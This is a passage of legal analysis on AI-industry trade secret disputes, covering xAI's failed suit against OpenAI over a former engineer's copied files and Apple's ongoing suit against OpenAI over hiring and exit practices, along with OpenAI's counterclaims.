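Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped to train Grok. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he had access to components across all of its technology. In the summer of 2025 the company helped him sell about $7 million of his shares, and he received the last of the money on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage, after renaming and compressing them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs.

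The engineer resigned on 28 July. xAI says he had already accepted OpenAI's offer by then. OpenAI says it made the offer that day and he accepted by 1 August, as the trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler reports in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. If OpenAI's dates are right, the alleged copying happened three days before the offer.

On 1 August, his last day, Li signed a certificate stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them all. xAI says it relied on this and let him leave without investigating him. It found the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. That was 17 days after the copying and eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. In Levandowski's case, Google took about ten months to find the copying.

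Li met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August with a criminal defence lawyer. xAI alleges that he admitted, both orally and in a handwritten statement, to taking its files and trying to hide it. On 18 August he agreed to let investigators copy and search his devices and accounts. xAI then found that he had not provided the password to the most important account. He had changed that password on the day xAI's demand letter arrived. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember it.

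The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room on 27 August, the day before xAI sued, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Li has denied wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

### The restraining order

Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer conceded at a hearing on 2 September that Lin would issue a temporary restraining order. Lin issued it that day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and passwords for up to 14 days, so that an examiner could find and delete xAI's confidential information. It also required him to list every place where he had ever kept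 that information. He could buy new devices and open new accounts, but could not move anything onto them from the old ones.

Lin also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. Until then, he could not discuss generative AI with those companies' employees, suppliers or customers. Read literally, the restriction on customers would have covered anyone who pays for ChatGPT.

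Neither California law nor the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a judge bar someone from a job merely for what they know, so Lin tied the ban to the files. Once the files were deleted, Li could work anywhere, regardless of what he remembered. In practice, the length of the ban depended on whether Li would reveal where the files were and on when xAI confirmed their deletion.

He had a strong reason to keep quiet, since a signed list of the accounts that held xAI's files could have helped prosecutors convict him of trade secret theft, which carries up to ten years in prison on each count. On 9 September Lin ruled that he had to appear for questioning but could invoke his right against self-incrimination in response to individual questions. She also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties.

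xAI's suit against Li was still active on 15 June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Lin's order meant that xAI had enough evidence for temporary protection, which is a long way from a judgment that he stole anything.

### Eight people who left for OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025, under the federal act and California's unfair competition law. It named eight engineers and executives who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and argued that OpenAI had recruited them to get at its secrets. OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the case.

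A judge who considers such a request assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make wrongdoing plausible, not merely possible. A plaintiff that passes this test can demand the other side's documents and question its staff, a process called discovery. xAI did not pass the test. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) sets out Lin's tentative views as of 30 January and discusses each of the eight people. She reached the same result in her 24 February ruling, which Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) summarises.

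| Former employee | What xAI alleged | Why this was not enough against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Copied all of xAI's source code and described its methods in an interview | He never worked at OpenAI, and no alleged fact showed that OpenAI knew it was hearing a trade secret |
| Jimmy Fraiture | Copied source code and a recording of Musk addressing staff | No alleged fact showed that he used either at OpenAI |
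| A finance executive | Knew xAI's data centre plans and answered its questions about confidentiality with an obscenity | People have many reasons to be hostile to a former employer |
| Two others | Kept work chats on their own devices and later shared information with a third party | No alleged fact showed that the chats held trade secrets or that they shared them for OpenAI's benefit |
| One other | Tried to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI | The attempt failed |
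| Two others | Left xAI for OpenAI | xAI did not allege that they took anything |

Lin wrote, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She thought xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees", but it had not sued them in this case. She also dismissed the competition claim because it rested on the same alleged theft, and California's trade secret law displaces other state claims based on such theft. She gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint.

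### Inducement

A company that gets someone to steal a secret for it is liable even if the thief never joins its staff. xAI's first evidence that OpenAI had done this was that Li and Fraiture had both exchanged messages with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time they copied files. The recruiter had sent Li a link to a cloud storage location, and xAI alleged that Li uploaded its source code to a cloud account the next day.

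OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) pointed out that this account was Li's own. It said that the recruiter's link led to ordinary paperwork about pay and benefits, and that xAI had not alleged that Li could upload anything there. In response to the suggestion that OpenAI's generous offers were payment for secrets, it argued that xAI had offered both men millions of dollars to stay, so a rival would have had to pay a lot for their skills alone.

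About four hours after one of Li's downloads, the recruiter wrote to him "nw!". xAI took this to mean "no way!", an excited reaction to getting its code. OpenAI said it meant "no worries". Lin found that even on xAI's reading, the message did not show that the recruiter had asked for the files or received them (Belanger, 2026, *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*). The court filings don't show what Li had written just before, so the message proves very little either way.

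In March xAI filed a new complaint that focused on Li's job interview. xAI alleged that OpenAI had targeted him because he was responsible for reinforcement learning and post-training (refining a model after its main training) on Grok 4, and because OpenAI was behind in both. OpenAI had asked him to present a past project, as it typically does with candidates, and engineers who specialised in those areas had interviewed him.

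Lin rejected this argument in her 15 June 2026 *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She held that employers routinely ask job candidates about their previous work, and that if this counted as inducement, they would risk liability every time they asked.

xAI had argued that a technical presentation on a competitor's proprietary methods is different from a conversation about work experience. This is a fair distinction, and Lin did not reject it. Her objection was that xAI alleged only a request to cover "technical aspects" of a project, and a good engineer can talk about those for an hour without giving away a secret. An interviewer who asked for the unpublished settings of a rival's latest training run would find little protection in her ruling. Apple's own lawsuit against OpenAI also concerns interview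 practices.

### Acquisition

A company can also be liable for acquiring a trade secret even if it did not ask anyone to steal it. But xAI had to show that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that Li was telling it a trade secret and had no right to do so.

xAI relied on Li's slides, whose first page bore the words "confidential material". By its description, they covered xAI's training recipes, which methods had given the best results, and problems it had found in training. An xAI engineer had confirmed that they disclosed several trade secrets. But xAI did not give Lin a copy, and it avoided alleging that Li had actually shown the slides to anyone.

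Lin saw an innocent explanation at each step. Li might have used the slides as notes and never read the label aloud. OpenAI's engineers might have thought the label referred to his agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment confidential. Even if they understood that the material was confidential to xAI, they might not have known it was valuable enough to be a trade secret. She contrasted this with a 2019 case in which a company allegedly received a report that bore Genentech's name, was marked confidential and internal, and came with a warning not to show it to others.

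The explanation about the recruitment agreement is hard to believe if the engineers saw the slides, since xAI and Grok were named in several places. Lin's point about the level of detail is stronger. Many engineers could describe how they trained a model in terms any specialist would know from published papers, and without the slides she could not tell whether Li had given more detail than that. xAI chose not to show her its best evidence, perhaps because it did not want to put the secrets in a court filing, although courts often accept such documents under seal.

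Lin added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI's engineers had known they were hearing secrets, because xAI alleged only that they had listened. She read "acquisition" in the federal act as requiring active conduct, citing *Silvaco v. Intel*, where the California court had held that inadvertently coming into possession of a secret does not count. xAI cited a Ninth Circuit ruling that had defined "acquire" under Idaho law as simply coming into possession, but Lin thought the ruling did not address the difference between active and passive conduct.

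This part of her reasoning is more open to dispute. It makes sense to protect an interviewer who hears a secret by accident, but xAI says OpenAI requested the presentation and picked specialists to hear it, which is not obviously passive. A future plaintiff with clearer evidence of what the interviewers wanted to know could argue this point more strongly.

In its defence, OpenAI told the court in October 2025 that discovery would show the presentation had never happened. Lin had to assume that it had happened, so the dismissal did not settle whether it did.

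### Use, and an employer's liability for a new hire

Employers are generally liable for what their employees do as part of their work, even if the employer has forbidden it, but not for what employees did before they joined. Lin combined these rules in the January notice. If someone steals secrets and then changes jobs, the new employer is liable only if it uses the secrets itself, or if the employee uses them at work and at least partly for the employer's benefit.

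Telling new staff not to bring secrets with them therefore gives an AI developer only limited protection. If a researcher ignores the instruction and copies a former employer's code into the new company's training software, the company may have to pay damages even if no manager knew. Companies thus have a reason to check what new hires bring.

Fraiture's case came closest to this situation. xAI alleged that on 31 July, a day after he accepted OpenAI's offer, he sent xAI's source code from his work laptop to a personal device. He remained on garden leave at xAI, still employed but no longer working, and started a similar job at OpenAI on 2 September. But xAI also alleged that he had deleted the code during his garden leave, and it identified nothing at OpenAI that resembled the code. Lin wrote that if a judge inferred use from such facts, a company would face liability whenever a new hire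 had secretly taken files from their last employer, which would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

Fraiture could still have remembered some of the code after deleting it. xAI alleged that he had kept it for at least a few weeks, so he could have studied it in that time. But xAI did not allege that he had studied it, and few people could memorise much of the source code of a large AI system.

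Lin has allowed a claim against a new employer to proceed on stronger allegations. In *Flexport v. Freightmate* (2025), the logistics company Flexport alleged that a former employee still had its secrets and that his new company had launched competing products at "incredible" speed, including one with functions similar to those of the stolen code. OpenAI cited the case to show what xAI's complaint lacked.

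### What xAI could not see

xAI's strongest argument was that the evidence it needed was inside OpenAI. At the hearing on 3 February its lawyers said that they could not find proof that OpenAI had urged anyone to steal until discovery began. They also asked Lin to consider the "whole gestalt" of the allegations, as Atkins (2026), in *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*, reported. There is something to this. Two engineers had allegedly copied source code within a week of each other, while talking to the same recruiter about the same competitor.

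Lin acknowledged the pattern in her February ruling but wrote that "without more" it did not make it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged the copying. A recruiter who is hiring several people from one company will naturally be in contact with all of them when they leave. Engineers may also copy code for reasons of their own, for instance to impress a new employer or because they consider it their own work. Nothing in xAI's allegations made these explanations less likely than a request from OpenAI.

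In March xAI asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence in its other litigation. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Lin refused on the grounds that a company should investigate before it sues. xAI also asked her to draw a conclusion from Li's refusal to say whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI. She replied that even if he had, OpenAI would not necessarily have known what they were.

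Lin's approach puts companies in a difficult position when a competitor hides its wrongdoing well. But the alternative would let any AI developer that lost a few engineers in one summer demand a rival's internal messages and perhaps its code, making the lawsuit itself a way to learn secrets. Judges can restrict who sees such material, and Lin had suggested borrowing controls from patent cases, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026). Even with those limits, the process would be expensive, and a start-up might not survive it, as FLIR's competitors found.

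Waymo had much more evidence when it sued Uber than xAI had against OpenAI, thanks to a supplier's misdirected email. xAI had been free to seek evidence from third parties in Li's case since September, but six months later it still did not allege any message in which OpenAI asked for xAI's files.

OpenAI also argued that xAI had sued in bad faith, which could entitle OpenAI to recover its legal fees under the federal act. Tishler notes that such awards are rare. Most courts require both that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the plaintiff had an improper motive.

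### The job Li never started

The restraining order protected xAI from Li but made it harder to hold OpenAI responsible for him. An employer's liability depends on what the employee does at work, and Lin rejected xAI's argument on this point because "Li never worked at OpenAI." In another post for Beck Reed Riden, Tishler concludes that a quick victory over an individual can undermine a later claim against the company that wanted to hire him.

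It is less certain that the order kept Li out of OpenAI. Tishler and Belanger both write that OpenAI withdrew its offer because of the order. But in an earlier post, Tishler writes that OpenAI, in its formal answer to the lawsuit, said it withdrew the offer shortly after Li accepted. Li had accepted by 1 August. He was due to start on 19 August, two weeks before Lin issued the order, but did not, so OpenAI had probably withdrawn the offer or postponed his start by that date. In that case, the order only ensured that OpenAI would not reverse its decision.

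Fraiture's example also suggests that xAI gave up little. He did join OpenAI, but the claim about him failed because xAI had no evidence that he used anything there. If Li had started on time, xAI would have needed the same kind of evidence about him. OpenAI could also have used Li's files without employing him if he had sent them, but xAI did not allege that he had.

A company in xAI's position would therefore be unwise to delay acting against a suspected thief in the hope of a better lawsuit later. If the files contain what xAI says, a court order keeping them from OpenAI is worth far more than a claim for damages that might take years to win. But a company that obtains such an order should not expect a large award from the rival as well.

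### Inferring use from speed

If xAI had got past the first stage, it would have had to prove that its secrets had gone into OpenAI's models. Even a company that knows what a former employee took may be unable to tell from outside whether a rival used it.

Courts have accepted indirect evidence of use in other industries. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware of copying its source code and founding a competitor, AllRide. WeRide could not inspect AllRide's code. But ten weeks after the former employee's last day, AllRide publicly showed a car with advanced driving abilities, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, like WeRide, while most competitors used the bumper or the mirror.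 The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position.

According to Beck Reed Riden, the court found this enough for a preliminary injunction. In 2020 the court ruled against AllRide without a trial because the company had destroyed evidence.

The argument from speed works only if honest development is very unlikely to be so fast. Suppose a judge initially sees a 20% chance that a competitor used stolen code, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a product like AllRide's would appear within ten weeks half the time with stolen code, but only 1% of the time without it, its appearance that quickly multiplies the odds by 50, to 12.5 to 1, or a probability of about 93%.

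For a large AI developer, the second figure is much higher. OpenAI employs thousands of people and was working on reinforcement learning long before it interviewed Li. Suppose its next model had a 90% chance of improving markedly at reasoning if it used xAI's methods, and a 70% chance if it did not. A marked improvement would multiply the odds by only about 1.3 and raise the judge's estimate from 20% to 24%. These numbers are invented, but the two cases do differ. AllRide was a new company with no products, while the leading AI developers all release better models every few months and often arrive at similar methods at about the same time.

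A rival's secret can speed up a large developer's work without raising suspicion. If xAI's training recipes had saved OpenAI two months, OpenAI's next model might have come out in October instead of December, and nobody outside the company would have known the original schedule.

### Evidence inside the company

The other signs that courts have relied on are also rare in AI. In a 2015 case, the software company Autodesk pointed to a competing product with the same odd bugs as its own, which was strong evidence of copying. Users of a chatbot never see the code that trained it, so they cannot notice bugs in that code. In another case, a plaintiff relied partly on patents that its competitor had filed soon after the alleged theft. But a developer that wants to keep a training method secret will not patent it, because patents are public.

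Tishler adds that even the people who build large models do not fully understand them. She quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in 2024 that his company had not solved how to interpret its models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who admitted something similar in 2025. She asks how a plaintiff can show that a particular stolen file contributed to one of a model's abilities if its builders cannot explain why it behaves as it does.

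Her point holds for outsiders, but it matters less once discovery begins. A plaintiff can then look for the secret in the work that produced the model instead of in the trained model itself. Engineers write training methods in ordinary code, record who changed what, log the settings of each run, and discuss the results in messages. If Fraiture had copied xAI's software into OpenAI's systems, the records would normally show his name and the date of the change. The same records could clear OpenAI by showing that it used a method long before he arrived.

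They would be less useful for something an engineer remembered. If someone tells a new team that a certain approach does not work, this may leave no trace in the code, because the team never runs the experiment. A setting that a researcher remembers may appear in the logs as one of many values the team tried, and she may have a plausible account of how she arrived at it.

The case settled little about knowledge that employees carry in their memories. If xAI describes the slides from Li's alleged presentation correctly, he could have told OpenAI's engineers much the same things without copying any files. Lin did not decide whether any of that information was a trade secret, whether Li or Fraiture stole anything, or what OpenAI could have done with Li's memories if he had joined. The suit against Li may yet decide whether he stole anything. To test what a rival may do with remembered knowledge,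 a company would probably have to name the exact fact that its former employee passed on and show that the rival had not already worked it out.

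## Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's counterclaims

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, accusing it of stealing secrets about consumer hardware, such as circuit boards, batteries and metal finishes, not AI models. OpenAI is developing its own devices and has hired hundreds of people from Apple. The case is relevant to AI developers because a court may rule on common exit and hiring practices, including what a company may ask job candidates and how it may advise them to resign. OpenAI countersued in November, accusing Apple of obtaining its secrets through an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and returned after six months. No court has decided whether either company stole the other's secrets.

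### The people Apple sued

The defendants in Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) are former Apple employees Tang Tan and Chang Liu, OpenAI's non-profit foundation, its commercial company, and io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI bought. Tan spent 24 years at Apple, where he became vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. In 2024 he co-founded io with other former Apple executives. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying io for about $6.5 billion, and Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Liu, an electrical engineer, worked at Apple for eight years and left for OpenAI on 22 January 2026.

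Apple accuses all five defendants of misappropriation under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. It also accuses the two men of breaching their confidentiality agreements. Apple did not sue under California's trade secret law, which would have required it to describe its secrets before demanding the defendants' documents.

Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, but its case depends on what a much smaller number allegedly did. Apple does not claim that the hiring itself was unlawful, and it accepts that some former employees will know secrets they have to keep.

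### Access after the last day

Apple alleges that Liu kept one of his work laptops and did not respond when it tried to arrange an exit interview. About 18 days after leaving, he allegedly found that a fault in Apple's login system still gave him access to its network storage. He allegedly wrote to a colleague who was still at Apple, "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny." Over several weeks, while working on OpenAI's hardware, he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages. Apple also alleges that the colleague kept him informed about its unreleased products until she joined OpenAI in April, and that he told her which confidential material to study for her interview.

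Levandowski took his files before he resigned, and xAI alleges that Li did the same. Even a thorough review of Liu's activity on his last day could not have found downloads he made in February.

In its August statement *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI says Apple manages access badly when people leave, so former employees can still reach files they do not want or know about. The statement also reproduces messages in which Apple staff asked Liu for help with their work in late January, mid-February and early March. He answered their questions about Apple's hardware. In March another person in the conversation called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

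The messages suggest that some people at Apple were careless about secrecy, since they discussed the company's hardware with someone who worked for a competitor. But the messages don't explain the alleged downloads. Nobody in them asks Liu to get anything from the network storage, and when his former colleagues needed a diagram, he told them which team folder to look in.

OpenAI's point about access could still help its defence, because Apple has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. Apple says the fault was previously unknown and affected few other people, none of whom appear to have taken anything. If that is true, the fault is weak evidence that Apple was careless. Evidence that Apple knew many former employees could still open its files, and did nothing, would damage its case much more.

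### Slides, prototypes and parts

According to Apple, OpenAI asked candidates to prepare a "Technical Deep Dive" with slides, bring design files and prototypes from recent work, and explain how they chose components and suppliers. Tan allegedly told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" for "show and tell", and used an internal code name to ask about the plan for an unannounced product. One candidate allegedly wrote that he had not known people could take such parts from the office. Another allegedly began downloading and photographing files about a secret project a few hours before Tan asked about it.

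OpenAI initially said that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets" (Fortune, 2026). In court it has accused Apple of trying to stop people from leaving for a competitor and of recasting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI also says that Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

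Employers routinely ask candidates about past projects, and Judge Lin found nothing wrong with that in xAI's case. Even a request for a physical part may be harmless, since anyone can buy an iPhone and take out its battery. A request for a part from an unreleased prototype would be more serious. It is unclear from the requests Apple quotes whether the batteries and circuit boards came from products already on sale, and Tan's defence may depend on this.

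OpenAI has also pointed to a website that lists Apple's internal code names and to its own interview guide, according to Cult of Mac. A code name that anyone can look up is hardly secret, but asking a candidate about plans for the product would still invite them to disclose a secret. Apple objected that a judge should not consider such material when deciding whether to dismiss a case. The guide could matter more later if it tells candidates to leave out confidential information and interviewers followed it.

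### Coaching people on how to resign

An internal Apple document for managers, marked "Need to Know", describes the checks Apple makes when someone leaves. Tan allegedly kept or obtained a copy, and he and others at OpenAI allegedly showed it to recruits before they gave notice. OpenAI also allegedly advised recruits not to say where they were going. If they did, Apple might remove them at once instead of leaving them with access to its systems for an ordinary two-week notice period. Apple further alleges that OpenAI told recruits they "won't sign anything at the exit interview" and wanted to hear immediately if Apple asked them to.

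Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said that neither mass hiring nor advising people on their exit is illegal in California, and that both "may actually be part of good business practice", as quoted in Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope*.

Much of the advice Apple describes fits his view. Employees have no general duty to tell an employer about a new job, and someone who signed a confidentiality agreement years ago has good reason to consult a lawyer before signing another document. A careful employer would want its recruits to leave their old jobs without taking confidential material, because it may be liable for what they bring.

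Lemley was speaking of only some of the allegations, however, and coaching is harder to defend if it is meant to give someone more time to copy files or to help them avoid detection. Apple infers that this was the intent, but the messages it quotes also have a more innocent reading. One mentions the "dreaded walk out", and people may prefer not to be escorted from the building after years at a company.

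The internal document is the most awkward part for OpenAI, because it belongs to Apple and a competitor has little legitimate use for it. A description of exit checks may not have enough economic value to be a trade secret, but Apple's contracts forbid employees from keeping any document that contains the company's confidential information.

Apple objects both that recruits concealed their plans so they could stay for two weeks and that some left without giving two weeks' notice. Either might hide theft, since staying gives an employee more time to copy files and leaving abruptly gives Apple less time to check. But an innocent employee moving to OpenAI must also do one or the other, unless they say where they are going and accept being escorted out. Apple could avoid relying on employees to disclose this by restricting access to sensitive projects whenever anyone resigns.

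### The warning in February

Apple said in its complaint that it wrote to OpenAI in February about its concerns and never received a response. OpenAI said that Apple's outside lawyers had emailed the wrong person after confusing two Asian surnames. The emails that OpenAI published do not fully support either account.

On 23 February an outside lawyer for Apple emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, with the subject line "Former Apple Employees at OpenAI Retaining Non-public, Confidential, and Proprietary Information". Minutes later he emailed Chang again, thanking him for a phone call that had not taken place. The next day he explained that he had meant the second email for one of the former employees, who had just called him. Chang replied to Apple's in-house lawyers, accusing the outside lawyer of lying about the call and asking whether he really represented Apple. The in-house lawyers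 confirmed that he did and invited Chang to direct any questions to the outside lawyer's firm. The published exchange ends there.

OpenAI says Apple raised none of the lawsuit's specific allegations at that time and then said nothing for five months. But OpenAI's most senior lawyer could tell from the email's subject line alone that Apple suspected former employees of keeping its documents. Apple could use the email at trial as evidence of what OpenAI had reason to know.

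### What Judge Davila has ordered

In August Apple told the court that it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI asked Judge Edward Davila to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple had never properly identified a protectable secret (MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026)). Apple answered that describing its secrets in detail in a public filing would reveal them.

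Before deciding whether to dismiss the case, Davila let Apple start gathering evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) sets out his order of 13 October:

| What Apple asked for | Davila's decision |
|---|---|
| Copies of devices that the defendants had already made for the lawsuit | Granted |
| Documents used to guide or conduct interviews of Apple candidates for hardware jobs | Granted |
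| Conversations on a messaging app between Liu and his former colleague since January 2026 | Granted |
| Sworn questioning of Liu, Tan and the colleague | Granted |
| Sworn questioning of a fourth person | Refused for now |
| All of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer hardware | Refused at this stage |
| Anything that fell under the term "Apple Originated Information" | Deferred until Apple defined the term more narrowly |

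Davila was persuaded that logs and other traces on devices might disappear if Apple had to wait. He also called OpenAI's fear that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous". But he noted that Apple had already given the defendants a preliminary list of its secrets.

Experts for both sides had examined Liu's devices. Apple's expert concluded that he used a file containing a trade secret in March 2026, while he was working for OpenAI. The defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform. Both findings could be true, because an engineer can use a file without giving it to an AI platform. Davila did not decide between them.

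At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. He was less comfortable with Apple's proposal to inspect every device and file store that held its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had only a few "bad apples", not 400, and that Apple would limit its inspections to a small number of people.

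Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]* that OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images, or exact copies, of 14 employees' devices. Those employees are about 3.5% of the roughly 400 who moved. The two sides agreed to submit a proposed order that would make an injunction unnecessary, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026).

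The headline of AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) goes too far in treating OpenAI's promise as an apparent admission that it has the secrets. A company can promise not to use something it denies having, and it gives up little if the denial is true. In November Apple said that OpenAI had "already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information" (Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026)). Apple was probably referring to an order based on this agreement, and such an order would not involve a finding of theft.

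Later in October, Davila ordered OpenAI to provide more details about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). He is not known to have ruled on the request to dismiss the case. The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

### The employee who went back to Apple

A few hours before the October hearing, OpenAI told the court about an employee it later called Employee X. He had joined from Apple, stayed for six months and then returned to Apple. OpenAI alleged that he had sent more than 100 confidential files about at least one unreleased device to his personal accounts, some of them on his last day, 2 June 2026. The files allegedly included pictures of the device, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. OpenAI also said it understood that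 he had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives.

Apple said it began investigating on the afternoon of Friday 9 October, when OpenAI told it about the files. By Monday it had found no confidential OpenAI information, and it asked for details that would help it search further. It says OpenAI went to court instead of replying. A search over one weekend cannot settle much, particularly if the files are in the man's personal accounts rather than on Apple's systems. Apple also said it has policies to prevent new employees from using a former employer's secrets. OpenAI similarly says Tan forbade his team to use such secrets.

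OpenAI filed its counterclaims on 27 November. *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (Pritchard, 2026) counts 12 of them. Some allege that Apple coerced and threatened suppliers that work with both companies. OpenAI now said that Employee X had left with "dozens" of its documents, in a passage quoted in *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026). The October filing had put the number at over a hundred, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

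OpenAI suggests, based on the timing, that he may have joined in order to steal the documents. But the timing would be the same if he had disliked his new job, asked for the old one back and kept his work files. The presentation is potentially more serious for Apple because he allegedly gave it at Apple's request, according to *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026). An employer that asks for a competitor's plans is in a much weaker position than one that never learns what a new employee has kept. If he already worked for Apple when he gave the presentation, OpenAI could also argue that he was using its secrets as part of his job.

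Apple denies the counterclaims and calls them "a transparent attempt to distract from the substance of Apple's lawsuit".

OpenAI says it learned of the transfers only through a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit. It told Apple about them about four months after Employee X left, and two months after publicly criticising Apple for not managing access properly when people leave. OpenAI's own exit checks seem to have missed more than 100 files, or else OpenAI found them and did not act.

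### Work files in personal accounts

A personal cloud account keeps the same files on every device where its owner is signed in. If an employee signs in on a work laptop and stores documents in the account, they remain there after the employee returns the laptop. The employee can therefore leave with hundreds of confidential files without copying anything on the last day, or even remembering that the files exist.

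OpenAI alleges that Apple "encourages and incentivizes" its staff to keep work files in personal iCloud accounts and discuss business through personal iMessage accounts. OpenAI also alleges that when employees leave, Apple prevents them from separating work from private material in an orderly way and continues to access their accounts. OpenAI calls this a trap that lets Apple accuse nearly any departing employee, and the new employer, whenever it wants to slow a competitor. Apple denies encouraging the practice and says the lawsuit concerns deliberate theft and is "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information".

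The messages OpenAI published give its claim some support. Around the time Liu left, a colleague at Apple was having trouble copying work files from Liu's personal iCloud account. Liu offered to leave the account signed in on the colleague's laptop but suggested disconnecting iMessage, because messages about Liu's new company might appear there. The colleague signed out about eight days after Liu's last day and said he had not kept a copy of the contents.

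At least one Apple team therefore relied on a personal account for its work. The exchange does not show that Apple told its staff to do this, let alone that it meant to entrap them. It also shows that using one account for both personal and work matters can expose either employer's information, since OpenAI's business could have appeared on an Apple laptop just as easily as Apple's files could have stayed with Liu.

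Former Apple employees who find old work files in a personal account may have broken their agreement with the company without meaning to, even if they have not misappropriated anything, because it forbids departing employees to take copies of confidential material in any form. Deleting the files may look like destroying evidence if a dispute has begun, but keeping them prolongs the breach. Sorting the files with the employer before leaving is much easier. Employees of AI developers can have the same problem with chat messages on their own phones, and xAI complained about such messages in the case of two former staff.

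OpenAI, Liu and Tan also say that Apple based its lawsuit on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he had left. Apple says it found the messages on its own laptops. Companies can usually inspect their own equipment, but a judge might treat private messages differently if they reached a laptop only because someone's personal account was still connected. If Davila does, Apple may have trouble relying on some of its best evidence.

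### Why Apple has got further than xAI did

Within about three months of suing, Apple had won the right to question three people under oath and had obtained OpenAI's promise about the disputed secrets. xAI never got that far against OpenAI. Differences between the two companies' allegations help explain Apple's progress, though Davila may still dismiss some or all of Apple's claims.

MBHB's *Apple v. OpenAI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that Apple drafted its complaint to avoid California's protection for people who change jobs. Apple could not win by objecting that OpenAI had hired hundreds of people who remember Apple's secrets, so it focused on a laptop that Liu did not return, files he downloaded and requests for prototypes.

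These allegations also involve OpenAI more directly than xAI's did. Tan is one of OpenAI's senior executives, and any written instructions to candidates would be the company's own. Liu allegedly downloaded Apple's files while he worked for OpenAI on competing products, whereas xAI's engineer never started his job there. Asking someone to bring a prototype is also more active than listening to a presentation, which was all that Lin thought xAI had alleged. The law firm Lowenstein points out that improper acquisition can be enough under the federal act. Apple might therefore win part of its case without proving that OpenAI's device contains anything of Apple's.

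Apple could describe what OpenAI allegedly told recruits because some of the messages were on Apple's laptops. xAI had little comparable evidence and wanted the court's help to look for it inside OpenAI. This difference was partly luck, since Apple would have had nothing to quote from a recruit who had used only a personal phone.

Theft may also be easier to prove in hardware than in AI. Apple alleges that OpenAI got one of Apple's suppliers to carry out a secret metal-finishing process by misleading the supplier into thinking Apple had agreed. If so, the supplier can testify, and an expert can examine the finished metal. When a researcher brings a training method to a competitor, there is usually no outside supplier to ask and no visible trace of the method in the finished model.

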